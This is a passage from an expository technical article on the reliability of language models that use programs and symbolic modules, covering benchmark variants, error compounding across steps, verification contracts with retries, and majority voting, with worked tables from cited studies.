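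These drops are far smaller than those Zhou and colleagues found. Haiku 4.5 is a stronger model than most of theirs, the two datasets changed the problems differently, and GSM-Symbolic was public before Haiku 4.5's training ended, so the model may have seen the variants. An interpreter also has little room to improve accuracy on arithmetic this easy, unlike on the heavier calculations in the three-route experiment. Kutakh cites an earlier benchmark, GSM-Plus, in which changing the numbers lowered accuracy by 11.8% with programs and 14.0% with prose. Adding irrelevant facts lowered accuracy more, by 41% to 44% with programs and 32% to 39% with prose.

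### How errors add up over several steps

If each of a derivation's n steps is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is `pⁿ`.

| Chance that each step is right | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

A step that uses a symbolic module is right if the model chose the right operation, column and value, because the computation itself is reliable. With a neural module, the output can still be wrong after the model has made those choices correctly. A ten-step derivation needs about 99.5% reliability at each step to be right 95% of the time. Combining steps doesn't necessarily help, since a larger step may be harder to get right.

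The formula assumes that errors are independent, but one misreading can affect several steps. Suppose a report gives Roth's total, average and best season "with Honda", and the model has a 90% chance of choosing the right filter. If it chose separately each time, all three filters would be right 73% of the time. If it interpreted "Honda" once and used the same filter throughout, all three would be right 90% of the time, and the other 10% of reports would be wrong but consistent. Lee and colleagues' parser shows a similar effect across pictures. It was 89.4% accurate on one picture and got all four right 75.2% of the time, compared with the 64% expected if errors were independent.

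A wrong step can also leave the answer unchanged, as when a partial match for "honda" still finds the correct best season for hb - honda. The share of correct answers can therefore exceed `pⁿ`, and the extra correct answers come from derivations that contain an error.

Contracts and retries change the formula by giving a step another chance. Suppose a contract detects a share d of wrong outputs and never rejects a right one, and the system retries until an output passes. If each attempt is independent, the accepted output is right with probability

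`p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))`

With p at 90% and d at 80%, this comes to 97.8%, and ten such steps would all be right about 80% of the time instead of 35%. If the model repeats the same mistake on every attempt, retrying adds no right answers. At each step, the contract then stops the system 8% of the time and lets a wrong output through 2% of the time.

The value of a retry therefore depends on what the check can detect. Panagopoulou and colleagues compared several checks using two small models, and the table shows average accuracy on three sets of image tasks. (The 43.2% is the mean of the three scores that the paper reports, because its printed average repeats one of them.)

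| Method | CodeLlama 7B | CodeGemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 35.1% | 41.3% |
| Retry after an error message | 37.9% | 43.2% |
| Most common answer from five programs | 43.3% | 45.5% |
| Retry after failing the picture tests | 48.7% | 47.4% |
| Best of five programs on the picture tests | 48.7% | 50.6% |

Error messages helped little because most wrong programs run without errors. A second retry based on the picture tests lowered CodeGemma's accuracy on the photograph questions from 45.8% to 44.4%. The researchers suggest that the model was rewriting programs that had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The drop is small compared with the variation between runs, but it illustrates how accuracy can fall while the programs improve.

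For the Roth table, a contract could require each year to appear only once before `count` returns a number of seasons. It would accept the rows for any single team and reject the full table, where the count is wrong. But whoever writes the contract has to anticipate the repeated year.

Voting also changes the chance of a correct answer, by an amount that depends on whether the runs make the same mistakes. If three independent runs are each right 90% of the time, at least two of them are right 97.2% of the time. If a misreading in one run always appears in the other two, the majority is right only 90% of the time. In Zhou and colleagues' study, taking the most common answer from ten chains of thought changed accuracy by less than two points for every model on both sets of variants. With the image programs, voting raised accuracy by eight points for CodeLlama and four for CodeGemma, probably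 because weaker models make more varied mistakes.

Voting on results from a single table also can't distinguish programs that agree on that table. When the question is how many seasons Roth raced for Yamaha, a program that counts rows and one that counts distinct years both return 4. Running both on the full table would distinguish them, since the first returns 12 and the second returns 11.
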